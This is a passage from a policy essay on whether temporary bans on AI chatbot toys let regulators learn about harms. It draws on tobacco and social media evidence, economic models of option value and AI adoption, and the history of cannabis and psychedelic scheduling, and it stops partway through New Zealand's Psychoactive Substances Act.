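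Tobacco companies had more success concealing what they knew about nicotine. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson called it an addictive drug in a private memo, yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe it was addictive. The public learned of the memo through a leak, and lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of other documents. Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Social Media Harm Abatement* that lawsuits over tobacco and opioids led to much better documentation of the harm. Meanwhile, decades of sales had made the industry rich enough to resist regulation. In 1965, 15 years after Doll and Hill's first paper, about 42% of American adults smoked.

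Social media has produced less conclusive evidence. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, and researchers still disagree about what such services do to teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames them for much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety. The psychologist Candice Odgers replies that most studies find only correlations, and that unhappy teenagers may go online more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

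Every user sees a different feed, and only the company has a record of it. Lubin and colleagues point out that the companies regularly run randomised trials on their own products, while outside scientists can rarely run trials on the platforms or see the companies' results. Companies also choose what to count. Facebook reported that 0.08% of content views were of posts that broke its rules on bullying, while surveys found that 11% of users aged 13 to 15 had been bullied in the past week. Both figures may be right, because a teenager who looks at 300 posts a day would, at a rate of 0.08%, see a bullying post more than once a week on average.

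Instagram's own surveys became public only because a court case forced their disclosure. In one week, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexually explicit content, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance, and 8% had seen content that depicted or encouraged self-harm. Legislators would have wanted those numbers years earlier, but those numbers don't measure how many of the same teenagers would have had similar experiences without Instagram.

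Outside researchers can sometimes study a product without the company's help. In 2018 a team of economists recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users and paid a random group of them to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier. The economists didn't need Facebook's permission, but they did need thousands of people who were using the site legally, so a ban prevents this kind of study. The study covered adults and lasted a month, so it couldn't settle the argument about teenagers.

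AI toys resemble social media more than cigarettes. A four-year-old cannot say how many hours she talked to a toy last month. Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days, Miko says it may keep biometric data for up to three years, and in 2025 PIRG could find no policy from FoloToy. Physical injuries are easier to follow, because American emergency rooms treat at least 150,000 toy-related injuries to children a year and the government counts them without relying on the makers. That count would include a burn but not loneliness, and the record of the burn might leave out that a toy bear had explained how to use matches.

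### Who should have to prove what

Many supporters of the toy laws would object to leaving the toys on sale to gather evidence, even if it worked. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California wrote that "children should not be the testing ground for unregulated AI companionship products", in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 867. After the musician Grimes, who promotes Curio's toys, compared the first children to play with them to "AI researchers", Murray and colleagues called the toys an "experiment on our kids".

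The objection also concerns the burden of proof. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) includes the quotation "We cannot rely on corporations to make decisions on the safety" of toys. LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reports that advocacy groups wanted Amazon to stop selling the toys until someone had proven them safe. J. Paul Wright of the British group Alliance 4 Children told Giella that the proof should be independent.

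The demand has a precedent in American law, which already requires an outside laboratory to test children's toys for hazards such as lead and small parts before anyone sells them. No equivalent test exists for what a toy says. Senator Padilla made the same comparison, arguing that the standards parents rely on for ordinary toys should extend to the technology inside toys.

Putting the burden of proof on sellers doesn't fully justify the laws, because neither statute gives sellers a way to submit proof. A laboratory can measure lead without involving children, but proof about the effects of a year's companionship has to come from them. In a properly run trial, an ethics committee would review the plan, parents would consent, and researchers would follow the children and stop if things went badly. Ordinary sale has none of these protections and little of the record-keeping, so it is a poor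 experiment as well as an unfair one.

A legislature can choose a policy between unsupervised sale and a total ban. The Cambridge researchers who watched children play with an AI toy asked for enforceable standards, tests with children before release, and labels so that parents know what a toy records. Hinduja argues that a toy is easier to regulate than a chatbot app because it is a physical object with an identifiable maker. This argument is more convincing for dangers like knives and matches than for emotional attachment, where a bad standard could give parents false confidence.

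### How much evidence should a rule need?

Governments face a similar problem with AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. According to the second edition (February 2026), a government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. The dilemma is sharper for a product ban, because evidence keeps arriving under most other early rules, and governments can use it to correct them.

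Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), argue that evidence should shape policy and policy should speed up the production of evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test systems in good faith.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but warn against demanding too much of it before acting. They argue that a high bar leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. It also suits companies that want to delay regulation, and the paper's examples include tobacco in the 1960s. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo contains the line "Doubt is our product." Casper and his colleagues recommend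 starting with rules that make companies gather and report information, such as registration, independent risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Governments need less evidence to justify these rules than to justify a ban.

The two papers differ mainly over what a government may do before it has good evidence. California and New York legislators acted on evidence of hazards alone, which Casper and his co-authors might defend. But the toy laws contain almost none of the evidence-gathering measures that both papers recommend. The Toy Association's request for a study instead of a moratorium is also open to suspicion, since tobacco companies called for more research too. Asking the association's members for their conversation logs would be one way to test whether the request is sincere.

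### When sale informs a regulator

Between 2023 and 2026, no American toymaker had to tell a regulator how many children talked to its toys or how those children fared. A reporting requirement would have helped if it had covered the right numbers. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Operators will have to report how often they referred users to a crisis service, but not how many users they have. Five hundred referrals would be alarming from 10,000 users (5%), but much less so from a million (0.05%).

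Reports also need checking, as Miko's 19 minutes show. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, including data that the companies would rather not share. For American social media, Lubin and colleagues propose that courts make access to data, including companies' own experiments, part of a judgment or settlement. A similar condition on toys would have to apply to both the maker and the company that runs the model, because either might have the conversation records.

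Even complete and honest records of the children who own a toy don't show what would have happened to them without it. Suppose that 20% of children are lonely and that the toy raises the figure to 22%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 6,500 children with the toy and 6,500 similar children without it. Lawful sale could supply the owners, but parents don't decide at random whether to buy a $200 robot, so the two groups might not be similar enough for a fair comparison. Smokers also differed from non-smokers in many ways, but none of those differences could plausibly explain a twentyfold gap in lung cancer deaths. A gap of two percentage points in loneliness could easily come from other differences between families that buy the toy and families that don't.

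## When does waiting teach a regulator something?

Selling chatbot toys openly didn't show how often they harm children. Legislators who ban a product for a few years usually hope to learn the answer in the meantime. They can learn some things even if nobody uses the product, as when engineers find better ways to test a language model. Economists call this *learning by waiting*. *Learning by doing* comes only from use and grows with the scale of use. A ban stops learning by doing, so the case for waiting depends on how much a legislature can learn without use of the product.

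### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the irreversible development of wild land. Suppose a dam would earn 6 a decade for two decades but destroy a valley that will be worth either 2 or 20 in the second decade, at even odds. Building now earns 12, and never building preserves a valley worth 11 on average, so a planner who expects to learn nothing should build.

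Now suppose that botanists will find out what the valley is worth by the end of the first decade. The planner can wait, then build if the answer is 2 (earning 6 in the remaining decade) or preserve the valley if the answer is 20. That plan is worth 13 on average, more than building now. The increase from 11 to 13 is the *option value* of waiting (strictly, the "quasi-option value"). It comes from being able to act on the botanists' answer, which a planner who has already built can't do, and it exists even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

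*Information and the concept of option value* distinguishes this option value from the value of the information itself. In this example, the botanists' answer is worth only 1, because a planner without it would build and earn 12. But the option value would disappear if nobody could find out what the valley is worth. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

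Supporters of the toy bans could borrow Arrow and Fisher's argument, because shops can start selling talking bears later, but a child can't repeat early childhood. However, botanists can survey a valley before anyone builds a dam, while nobody can study how a toy affects children if no child has it. Waiting would help more with other questions, such as whether engineers can keep a toy's safeguards working throughout a long conversation.

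### Stopping after a bad start

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. As *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains, the seller is often in the same position as a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown payouts. This is called the *bandit problem* because slot machines are nicknamed one-armed bandits. Each pull earns money and gives information, but only about the machine pulled. The gambler earns more today by playing the machine that looks better, but playing the other one may reveal that it is better.

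Even with the best strategy, a gambler can settle permanently on the worse slot machine. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, note that this can happen if the machines are independent and the gambler values money today above money later. After enough bad luck on the better machine, another pull costs more than the information is worth.

If legislators ban a product because they expect it to do more harm than good, and learn nothing about it during the ban, the same reasoning will lead them to renew the ban. *Regulatory fog* (Warren and Wilkening, 2012) models this problem. In the model, the need for a regulation changes at random over time, and the regulation itself makes it harder for the regulator to see whether it is still needed. The regulator keeps rules much longer than one who can see everything, and often keeps them indefinitely.

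Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a related bias the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose 100 products on sale all do more good than harm, but each has a one-in-five chance each year of looking bad through bad luck. A legislature that bans a product after one bad year will have banned about 67 of them after five years. If 100 other products are harmful, and each has a one-in-five chance each year of looking good, about four will still be on sale after two years and probably none after five. Continued use exposes the harmful products that got lucky, but good products banned after an unlucky year stay banned because nobody tries them again.

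Giving every banned product a second chance would rescue many of the good ones but also expose people to the harmful ones again. Denrell and March make the general point that protections against the bias raise the risk of sticking with a bad option. Partial restrictions are also subject to the bias. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who use a disliked option less often without giving it up.

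The hot stove story only partly fits chatbot toys. Their bad start was more than bad luck, since PIRG found failing safeguards two years in a row. But PIRG would not have learned that the Kumma bear had improved if it had not tested the bear again.

Other people's choices can correct the bias. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of the research, friends and employers push people to try things they would have avoided, and a state can similarly learn from a neighbour that allows a product. But each state would rather its neighbour took the risk. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes this problem in groups whose members learn from one another's choices. Individuals are reluctant to experiment for the sake of others, and the group often gives up on the best option.

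### Three models of AI regulation

Economists have applied these ideas to AI, with results that depend on how they assume regulators learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risks just by waiting. In their model, the technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses. If this disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology. The best policy in the model is to adopt it gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest, and usually to speed up later.

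In a numerical example from the working-paper version, by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), society initially believes a disaster has a 20% chance of happening. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would also do more damage. Learning by waiting is slow in this example, since five years without a disaster lower the estimated chance only from 20% to about 16%.

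Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper also offers the best theoretical support for a temporary ban on one kind of product. They prove that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free. California did something similar when it banned chatbots in children's toys and left them legal in most other products. Years without trouble under such a ban would reveal little about the toys, but years without trouble from adult chatbots might reassure a legislature. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mainly for simplicity, that adoption does not affect the speed of learning, and acknowledge that early adoption might speed it up and justify experiments in a few sectors.

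*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) makes the opposite assumption. Its model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it, so adoption by a tenth of them gives a 10% chance. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in one period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful (*d* > *b*), and *μ* the probability that it is harmful.

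If regulators can withdraw the technology, the best choice is all or nothing. Full adoption in the first period reveals the truth, and it is worth the risk when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*),

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. (Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its proof gives a plus.) Take *b* = 10 and *d* = 30. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the probability of harm is below 10/30, or 33%. With learning, and with the second period counting as much as the first, the limit rises to 20/40, or 50%. A regulator who expects the technology to do more harm than good may therefore still want to release it, so as to find out.

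If adoption is irreversible, Gans's advice depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. A regulator who expected to approve the technology should slow down, because discovering the harm no longer makes it possible to escape it. A regulator who is only mildly pessimistic may want to release a little of the technology to learn about it. Gans also tries Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", and finds that it never gives a reason to speed up.

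*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. The best policy is a cap on scale that the regulator raises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the firm with only its own information.

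A firm can expand untaxed up to the cap, but no further, and may stop whenever it likes. If it privately learns bad news, it will slow down, which is good for society, and if it is overconfident, the cap will stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the firm knows or wants. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. A tax alone works less well. The paper shows that a taxed firm can keep expanding because no disaster has happened yet, long after the regulator would have stopped.

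| | How regulators learn | Can adoption be reversed? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | With time | Not in every sector | Gradual adoption, least dangerous sectors first |
| Gans | By use, in proportion to scale | Yes | Full adoption, unless harm is too likely |
| Gans | By use, in proportion to scale | No | Slower adoption for optimists, sometimes a small release for pessimists |
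| Koh and Sanguanmoo | With time and by use | No | A cap on scale that moves with the evidence |

A ban is a cap of zero, and under that cap the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model learns only by waiting. Starting at zero may be right if the harm from early sales would outweigh the value of the evidence they would produce. But the cap in their model changes as evidence arrives. Unless legislators step in, California's cap will stay at zero until the end of 2030 and then expire, whatever anyone has learned by then.

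Toys are easier to manage than the technology in this model because a state can take them off the shelves again. It would be harder to make up for the years a child has lost.

Waiting can also help even if the regulator learns nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a technology that may become safe over time as engineers or legislators find remedies, which may be harder to find once the technology is widespread. Senator Padilla makes this kind of argument in hoping that four years would allow time to modernise California's guardrails.

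### A trial against a five-year ban

Suppose a product sold to everyone who wants it is worth +10 a year to society if it is safe and −20 a year if it is harmful. The two cases are equally likely, and a gain in five years counts as much as a gain today. Full sale is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 a year on average, and a five-year ban is worth 0. A legislature that had to choose once, with no chance to learn, should therefore choose the ban.

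The legislature could instead allow a one-year trial with 1% of the would-be users, at an expected cost of 1% of 5, or 0.05. Let *q* be the probability that the trial reveals the truth. If the trial shows that the product is safe, shops sell it for the remaining four years and society gains 40. In every other case the ban stays. The plan is worth

*q* × 0.5 × 40 − 0.05 = 20*q* − 0.05,

which is better than the ban whenever *q* is above 0.25%. Even a poor trial would be worth running.

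All of the 20*q* comes from discovering that the product is safe. Discovering harm adds nothing, because the ban would have stayed anyway. This matters when a trial can find harm but can't prove safety, because a harmful product might pass by luck. If the trial detects a harmful product with probability *s*, a clean result justifies allowing sales only when *s* is above one half. With *s* = 0.4, the ban would stay in place whatever the trial found.

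Full sale for one year would also be a kind of trial, and Gans's model supports it. If it were certain to reveal the truth, it would lose 5 and gain 20, for a net gain of 15. A 1% trial does better only if *q* is above about 75%. But full sale would reveal the truth only if somebody kept track of the users.

The table compares the plans when *q* is 50%. It assumes that a year of full sale always reveals whether the product is safe, unless the damage is slow to appear, and that the legislature would lift the ban as soon as it learned that the product was safe.

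| Situation | Five-year ban | One-year trial with 1% of users | Full sale for a year, then a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0 | 9.95 | 15 |
| A harmful product also injures its users for life | 0 | 4.95 | −485 |
| Nobody can see the damage for ten years | 0 | −0.05 | −5 |
| Another country has an even chance of revealing the truth after a year | 10 | 14.95 | 15 |
| Lifelong injury, and evidence from another country | 10 | 9.95 | −485 |

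The lifelong injury in the table would cost society 1,000 if every would-be user had it, as much as 50 years of the ordinary damage. The injury adds an expected cost of 5 to a 1% trial, so the trial is worth 20*q* − 5.05 and is better than the ban only if *q* is above about 25%. A bigger trial could raise *q* but would also injure more people. A trial with more than about 4% of would-be users is worse than the ban even if it is certain to reveal the truth.

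That limit could rule out a study large enough to be useful. Detecting a rise in loneliness from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 children with the toy, or 6.5% of the 100,000 would-be users in the earlier example. If the harm ended when the children gave up the toys, the trial's expected loss would be only about 0.3. If the harm lasted for life, the expected loss would be about 33, more than the trial's potential gain of 20.

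This comparison is unfavorable to the trial because it counts 50 years of injury but only five years of benefit. Each extra year the answer remains useful adds 5*q* to the trial's value, if the legislature would otherwise have kept renewing the ban. But AI products change quickly, and an answer about a 2027 toy may not apply to a 2031 one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, accounts for this loss of relevance. Knowledge gained early protects people for longer but loses more of its value by the time a given later model appears. If the answer about the toy stayed useful for only two years, the basic trial would be worth 10*q* − 0.05.

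A trial can slow this loss by producing findings that still apply to later models. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, the value of early use depends on whether its lessons carry over to the next system. A record of the answers one toy's model gave would soon be out of date, but a reliable way to measure a child's attachment to a toy could be used on any toy, including one running on a model released years later.

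If the damage stays hidden for ten years, a one-year trial has an expected loss of 0.05 and reveals nothing about it. If legislators then treated a clean first year as proof of safety and opened sales for the remaining four years, the expected loss would be about 20. A five-year ban would end too soon to reveal the damage, and even a ten-year ban would reveal nothing unless somebody had used the product at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes side effects like this, which take both use and time to appear. For a toy, one solution would be for researchers to spend a decade following a small group of children who used it early.

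Evidence from abroad makes a domestic trial less valuable, because the other country may find the answer first. If each country has an independent 50% chance of finding it, the domestic trial raises the chance of learning the truth from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth another 5, still far more than the loss from the basic trial. But if users risk a lifelong injury, the loss from the trial is 5.05, and the ban is slightly better.

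### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation leaves out the work of funding a trial, recruiting users and measuring how they fare. The models also don't specify who should do this work. Gans assumes a single regulator who sees any sign of harm, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set and enforce the limits. A toymaker has the product and the conversation logs, but it also has an interest in the result. Gans cites other economists' finding that companies generally have less incentive to look for harms than society would want.

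The result must also persuade the legislature. Regulators in these models revise their beliefs correctly when evidence arrives, but a real legislator may distrust a study that a toymaker paid for, or may have decided that no teddy bear should contain a chatbot. If there is only a one-in-five chance that legislators would accept a finding of safety, a basic trial with *q* = 50% is worth 1.95 instead of 9.95. A legislature that would never lift the ban has no reason to run the trial.

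Some harms may exist only at full scale. If a trial gave talking bears to 1% of children, most classes of 25 would have no child with a bear, and very few would have more than one. If children stop playing together only once most of their class has a bear at home, the trial would miss that harm. Gans similarly argues that a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it. To detect such harms, a regulator would have to let the product reach full scale somewhere, perhaps in a few whole towns, and accept that the children there might be worse off.

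## What happened to the evidence on prohibited drugs?

In 1970 Congress put cannabis in the strictest category of American drug control. Roger Egeberg, then assistant secretary for health, had written that scientists still knew too little about the plant and recommended the category "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". Fifty-six years later, all cannabis except some medical products is still in that category. Drug bans have lasted much longer than any AI ban, so they provide a longer record of what a government can learn about something it has forbidden.

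### How Schedule I works

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use", and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs the system, and its *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (Schwartz, Lonich and colleagues, 2026) gives the full wording of these criteria. Nobody may make, dispense or possess a Schedule I drug outside federally approved studies, and the DEA must set a yearly quota for how much manufacturers produce for those studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

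The DEA can move a drug to a lower schedule after the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has evaluated the science. From 1992 it used a five-part test to decide whether a drug had an accepted medical use. The drug's chemistry had to be known and reproducible, there had to be adequate safety studies and well-controlled studies of whether the drug worked, qualified experts had to accept it, and the evidence had to be widely available. A drug therefore stayed in Schedule I until somebody ran good trials, but being in Schedule I made those trials hard to run. MJBizDaily's *Feds weighed state-regulated MMJ programs, compared marijuana to alcohol in rescheduling recommendation* describes the same circular problem. The FDA Law Blog's *Joint Basis for FDA/HHS Marijuana Rescheduling Recommendation Unveiled* explains that the DEA had to refuse petitions to reschedule cannabis for as long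 as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no accepted medical use. The DEA refused two petitions on the same day in August 2016.

Companies have gathered enough evidence to get single products out of Schedule I, despite its restrictions on research. In 1985 the FDA approved Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC (the main intoxicant in cannabis), for nausea during chemotherapy, and the DEA took it out of Schedule I the next year. In 2018 the FDA approved Epidiolex, a purified cannabis extract for severe childhood epilepsy, and within three months the DEA moved it to Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule. Each medicine had a fixed recipe to test and a company that could expect a monopoly on it. Anybody can grow the plant itself, so no company had much reason to pay for the trials needed to move it out of Schedule I.

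### What a researcher had to do

In 2010, a doctor who wanted to test smoked cannabis on patients first had to send the study design to the FDA, which had 30 days to object. An ethics board at the doctor's institution also reviewed the risks to participants. Trials of any drug need ethics review, and trials of new drugs need FDA review, but cannabis's legal status added further steps. If the study was privately funded, a Public Health Service panel also had to judge its scientific merit, a requirement the government dropped in 2015. The doctor then needed a DEA registration that named the drug and the study site, and in some states a second licence. DEA inspectors checked the safe where the cannabis would be stored, and staff had to account for every gram.

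In 1968 the US government hired the University of Mississippi to grow cannabis for research, and for more than 50 years the DEA licensed no other grower. Lyle Craker, an agronomist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to grow cannabis for other scientists. An administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA refused in 2009. It invited new growers to apply in 2016 and approved the first of them in 2021. Shops in states that had legalised cannabis were selling much stronger and more varied products than the Mississippi farm supplied, so even a careful federal trial could test something that patients didn't use.

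The psychiatrist Sue Sisley wanted to find out whether cannabis helped veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | The FDA clears the design |
| March 2014 | HHS agrees to supply cannabis |
| Later in 2014 | Sisley's university declines to renew her contract, and Colorado grants the trial about $2 million |
| April 2016 | The DEA gives its approval |
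| Early 2017 | The first veteran takes a dose |
| March 2021 | The team publishes its results |

Eighty veterans smoked one of three kinds of cannabis or a placebo for three weeks. All four groups improved, and none of the cannabis groups did significantly better than the placebo group. Getting this result took ten years, and it applied only to Mississippi cannabis. Drug law caused only part of the delay, since the team also had to find money and a new home for the study.

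In 2017 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reviewed the research on cannabis and health and listed several barriers to it. Cannabis's Schedule I classification and other regulations made research harder, scientists struggled to get cannabis of the right quantity, quality and type, funding came from too few kinds of sources, and researchers lacked standard ways to measure exposure.

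Five years later Congress passed the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act. It gives the DEA 60 days to approve a complete application or ask for more information, and lets researchers make many changes to a study without new permission. Congress could have passed such a law in 1971 without legalising any sale, so some of the evidence was lost because of how officials ran the ban.

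### Slowed, but not stopped

Defenders of scheduling can reply that much research went ahead. The DEA reported in 2016 that it had approved every application from researchers who wanted to use the government's cannabis in studies HHS had judged worthwhile. In January 2019, 542 people were registered to study cannabis or its components, up from 384 two years earlier. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, spent about $111 million on 281 projects on cannabis-type compounds in 2015. The National Academies committee considered more than 10,000 abstracts.

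Only 49 of the 281 projects studied possible medical benefits, the question the law depended on, and they received about $21 million, or 19% of that money. The largest funder was the National Institute on Drug Abuse, whose job is to study addiction. A government that has banned a drug tends to pay for research on its dangers, so the number of studies overstates how much anybody is learning about benefits.

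Approval figures also leave out people who never applied. A young scientist who saw Craker wait eight years for a refusal might well have chosen another subject, and no agency records such choices.

### How cannabis left Schedule I, in part

Cannabis trials under the federal ban didn't persuade the government to change its policy, but states began to allow cannabis use that federal law prohibited, starting with California in 1996. In August 2023, after President Biden asked for a review, HHS recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III, which includes ketamine and some medicines containing codeine.

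HHS's *Basis for the Recommendation to Reschedule Marijuana into Schedule III* (2023) replaced the five-part test with two questions: whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience of using the drug medically under state programmes that their regulators accepted, and whether credible scientific evidence supported at least one of those uses. On the first, the review, as quoted by Marijuana Moment, reported that more than 30,000 practitioners in 43 states and other jurisdictions could recommend cannabis to over six million registered patients. On the second, HHS found enough support for treating chronic pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea during chemotherapy.

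Opponents correctly called this a change of test, and at a hearing in 2026 they argued that the five-part test should still apply. The Justice Department's legal office had rejected that view in 2024, saying that the old test ignored what doctors were doing with state approval and confused an "accepted" use with one that the FDA had approved or might approve.

The existence of six million patients is good evidence that doctors accept cannabis, but weaker evidence that it works. A patient whose back pain eases after a month on cannabis might have got better anyway. The state programmes' records were also poorly suited to testing whether it works. Cannabis Wire (2024) highlights HHS's remark that only nine jurisdictions tracked the amounts dispensed to patients, although most followed each plant from seed to sale. Regulators had designed the tracking to stop theft and smuggling, so it could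 show where the cannabis went, but often not how much each patient took.

On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department moved to Schedule III any cannabis medicine that the FDA approves and any cannabis covered by a state medical licence. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, used a power tied to drug treaties that let him skip the usual findings, though he chose to follow those of HHS. The Justice Department (2026) quoted him as promising research on safety and efficacy. The DEA's rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), lets registered researchers buy cannabis from state-licensed suppliers that are also registered with the DEA. This is the largest practical gain for scientists, who can now test what patients take. The Congressional Research Service cautions that researchers must still meet registration rules specific to cannabis, which may limit the benefit.

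An administrative judge, Derek Julius, heard evidence between 29 June and 15 July on the wider question of moving all cannabis to Schedule III. The only outside participants were opponents of the move, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), a report by NORML, which campaigns for legalisation. In September Julius paused the case over a federal watchdog's report on gaps in the scheduling procedure. The watchdog had found that the DEA agreed with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, according to Hasse (2026) in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. Angell (2026), in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, reported on 6 November that the final briefs were in and the parties were waiting for the judge's recommendation, after which the DEA decides.

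The partial rescheduling of marijuana is already in effect. On 30 October the DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Marijuana is now a Schedule III drug when sold by a registered medical dispensary but still a Schedule I drug when sold by a recreational shop.

### Psychedelics and the problem of blinding

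LSD, psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms) and MDMA (ecstasy) are a better test than cannabis of what happens when lawful use falls almost to nothing. Cannabis had millions of users and supportive state governments, while these drugs had fewer users and, for decades, no state programme.

David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2013 that controls on cannabis, MDMA and psychedelics had made it difficult, and often almost impossible, to study how these drugs work and whether they could treat illnesses such as depression. Nutt's group in London later took 32 months to get from winning a grant to giving its first patient psilocybin. That trial, published in 2016, had 12 patients with depression that other treatments had not relieved. Eight were free of depression a week after treatment, and five were still free of it after three months. Because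 the trial had no comparison group, its results could only justify a larger trial.

The early research died out partly for reasons other than the ban. Psychiatrists had treated thousands of patients with LSD in the 1950s and 1960s, but few of their studies had proper comparison groups. The historian Matthew Oram argues that American research declined mainly because of the 1962 law that required proof of efficacy. Researchers could not fit a treatment that combined a drug with intense psychotherapy into a controlled trial. Sandoz, which made LSD, stopped supplying it in 1965, before Congress banned possession. American clinicians continued some federally approved work into the 1970s.

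Large trials eventually followed. In 2022 the company Compass Pathways reported a trial of psilocybin in 233 people with hard-to-treat depression. Three weeks after a single dose, those who took 25 milligrams had improved by 12 points on a 60-point scale, compared with 5.4 points for those who took 1 milligram. A later trial, with first results in 2025, found a smaller advantage of 3.6 points over a placebo after six weeks.

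MDMA came closest to approval. The DEA put it in Schedule I in 1985, and the agency's own administrative judge later advised against that. A non-profit group spent decades raising donations for trials, and the first patient with PTSD took the drug in an FDA-approved study in 2004. In the second of two final-stage trials, published in 2023, 104 people had psychotherapy with either MDMA or a placebo. Among those who finished, 71% of the MDMA group and 48% of the placebo group no longer met the definition of PTSD.

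In August 2024 the FDA refused to approve the MDMA treatment and asked for another trial. A trial is *blind* when participants don't know which treatment they received, so that hope or disappointment affects both groups equally. But MDMA has unmistakable effects, and when the researchers asked, 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group guessed correctly. People who realised they had received the placebo may have felt let down and recovered less, which would account for an unknown part of the 23-point gap. About 40% of participants had taken MDMA before, so they may have expected it to help. FDA reviewers also objected that the company had not properly recorded euphoria and other effects relevant to abuse.

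Scheduling slowed each attempt to solve the blinding problem, though the problem would exist even if pharmacies sold MDMA over the counter. The group took 19 years to get from its first patient to its application, and the FDA responded by asking for another large trial. In April 2026 the president signed an order expanding the review of psychedelic drugs (FDA Law Blog, 2026).

### New Zealand's unused pathway

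New Zealand tried to avoid the circle by giving makers a way to get products approved despite its ban. In the early 2010s, its shops sold synthetic cannabis and other new drugs, and whenever the government banned one chemical, makers switched to a slightly different one. In July 2013, Parliament voted 119 to 1 to pass the Psychoactive Substances Act, which banned all these drugs unless a maker could show that its product posed no more than a low risk of harm. This procedure is called an *authorisation pathway*, and neither toy law has one.

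Because testing would take time, the New Zealand government gave interim approval to several dozen products already on the market. The number of shops selling them fell from several thousand to about 150, and the regulator withdrew several products after reports of harm. For nine months, the country had a small legal market and a list of the products sold in it.

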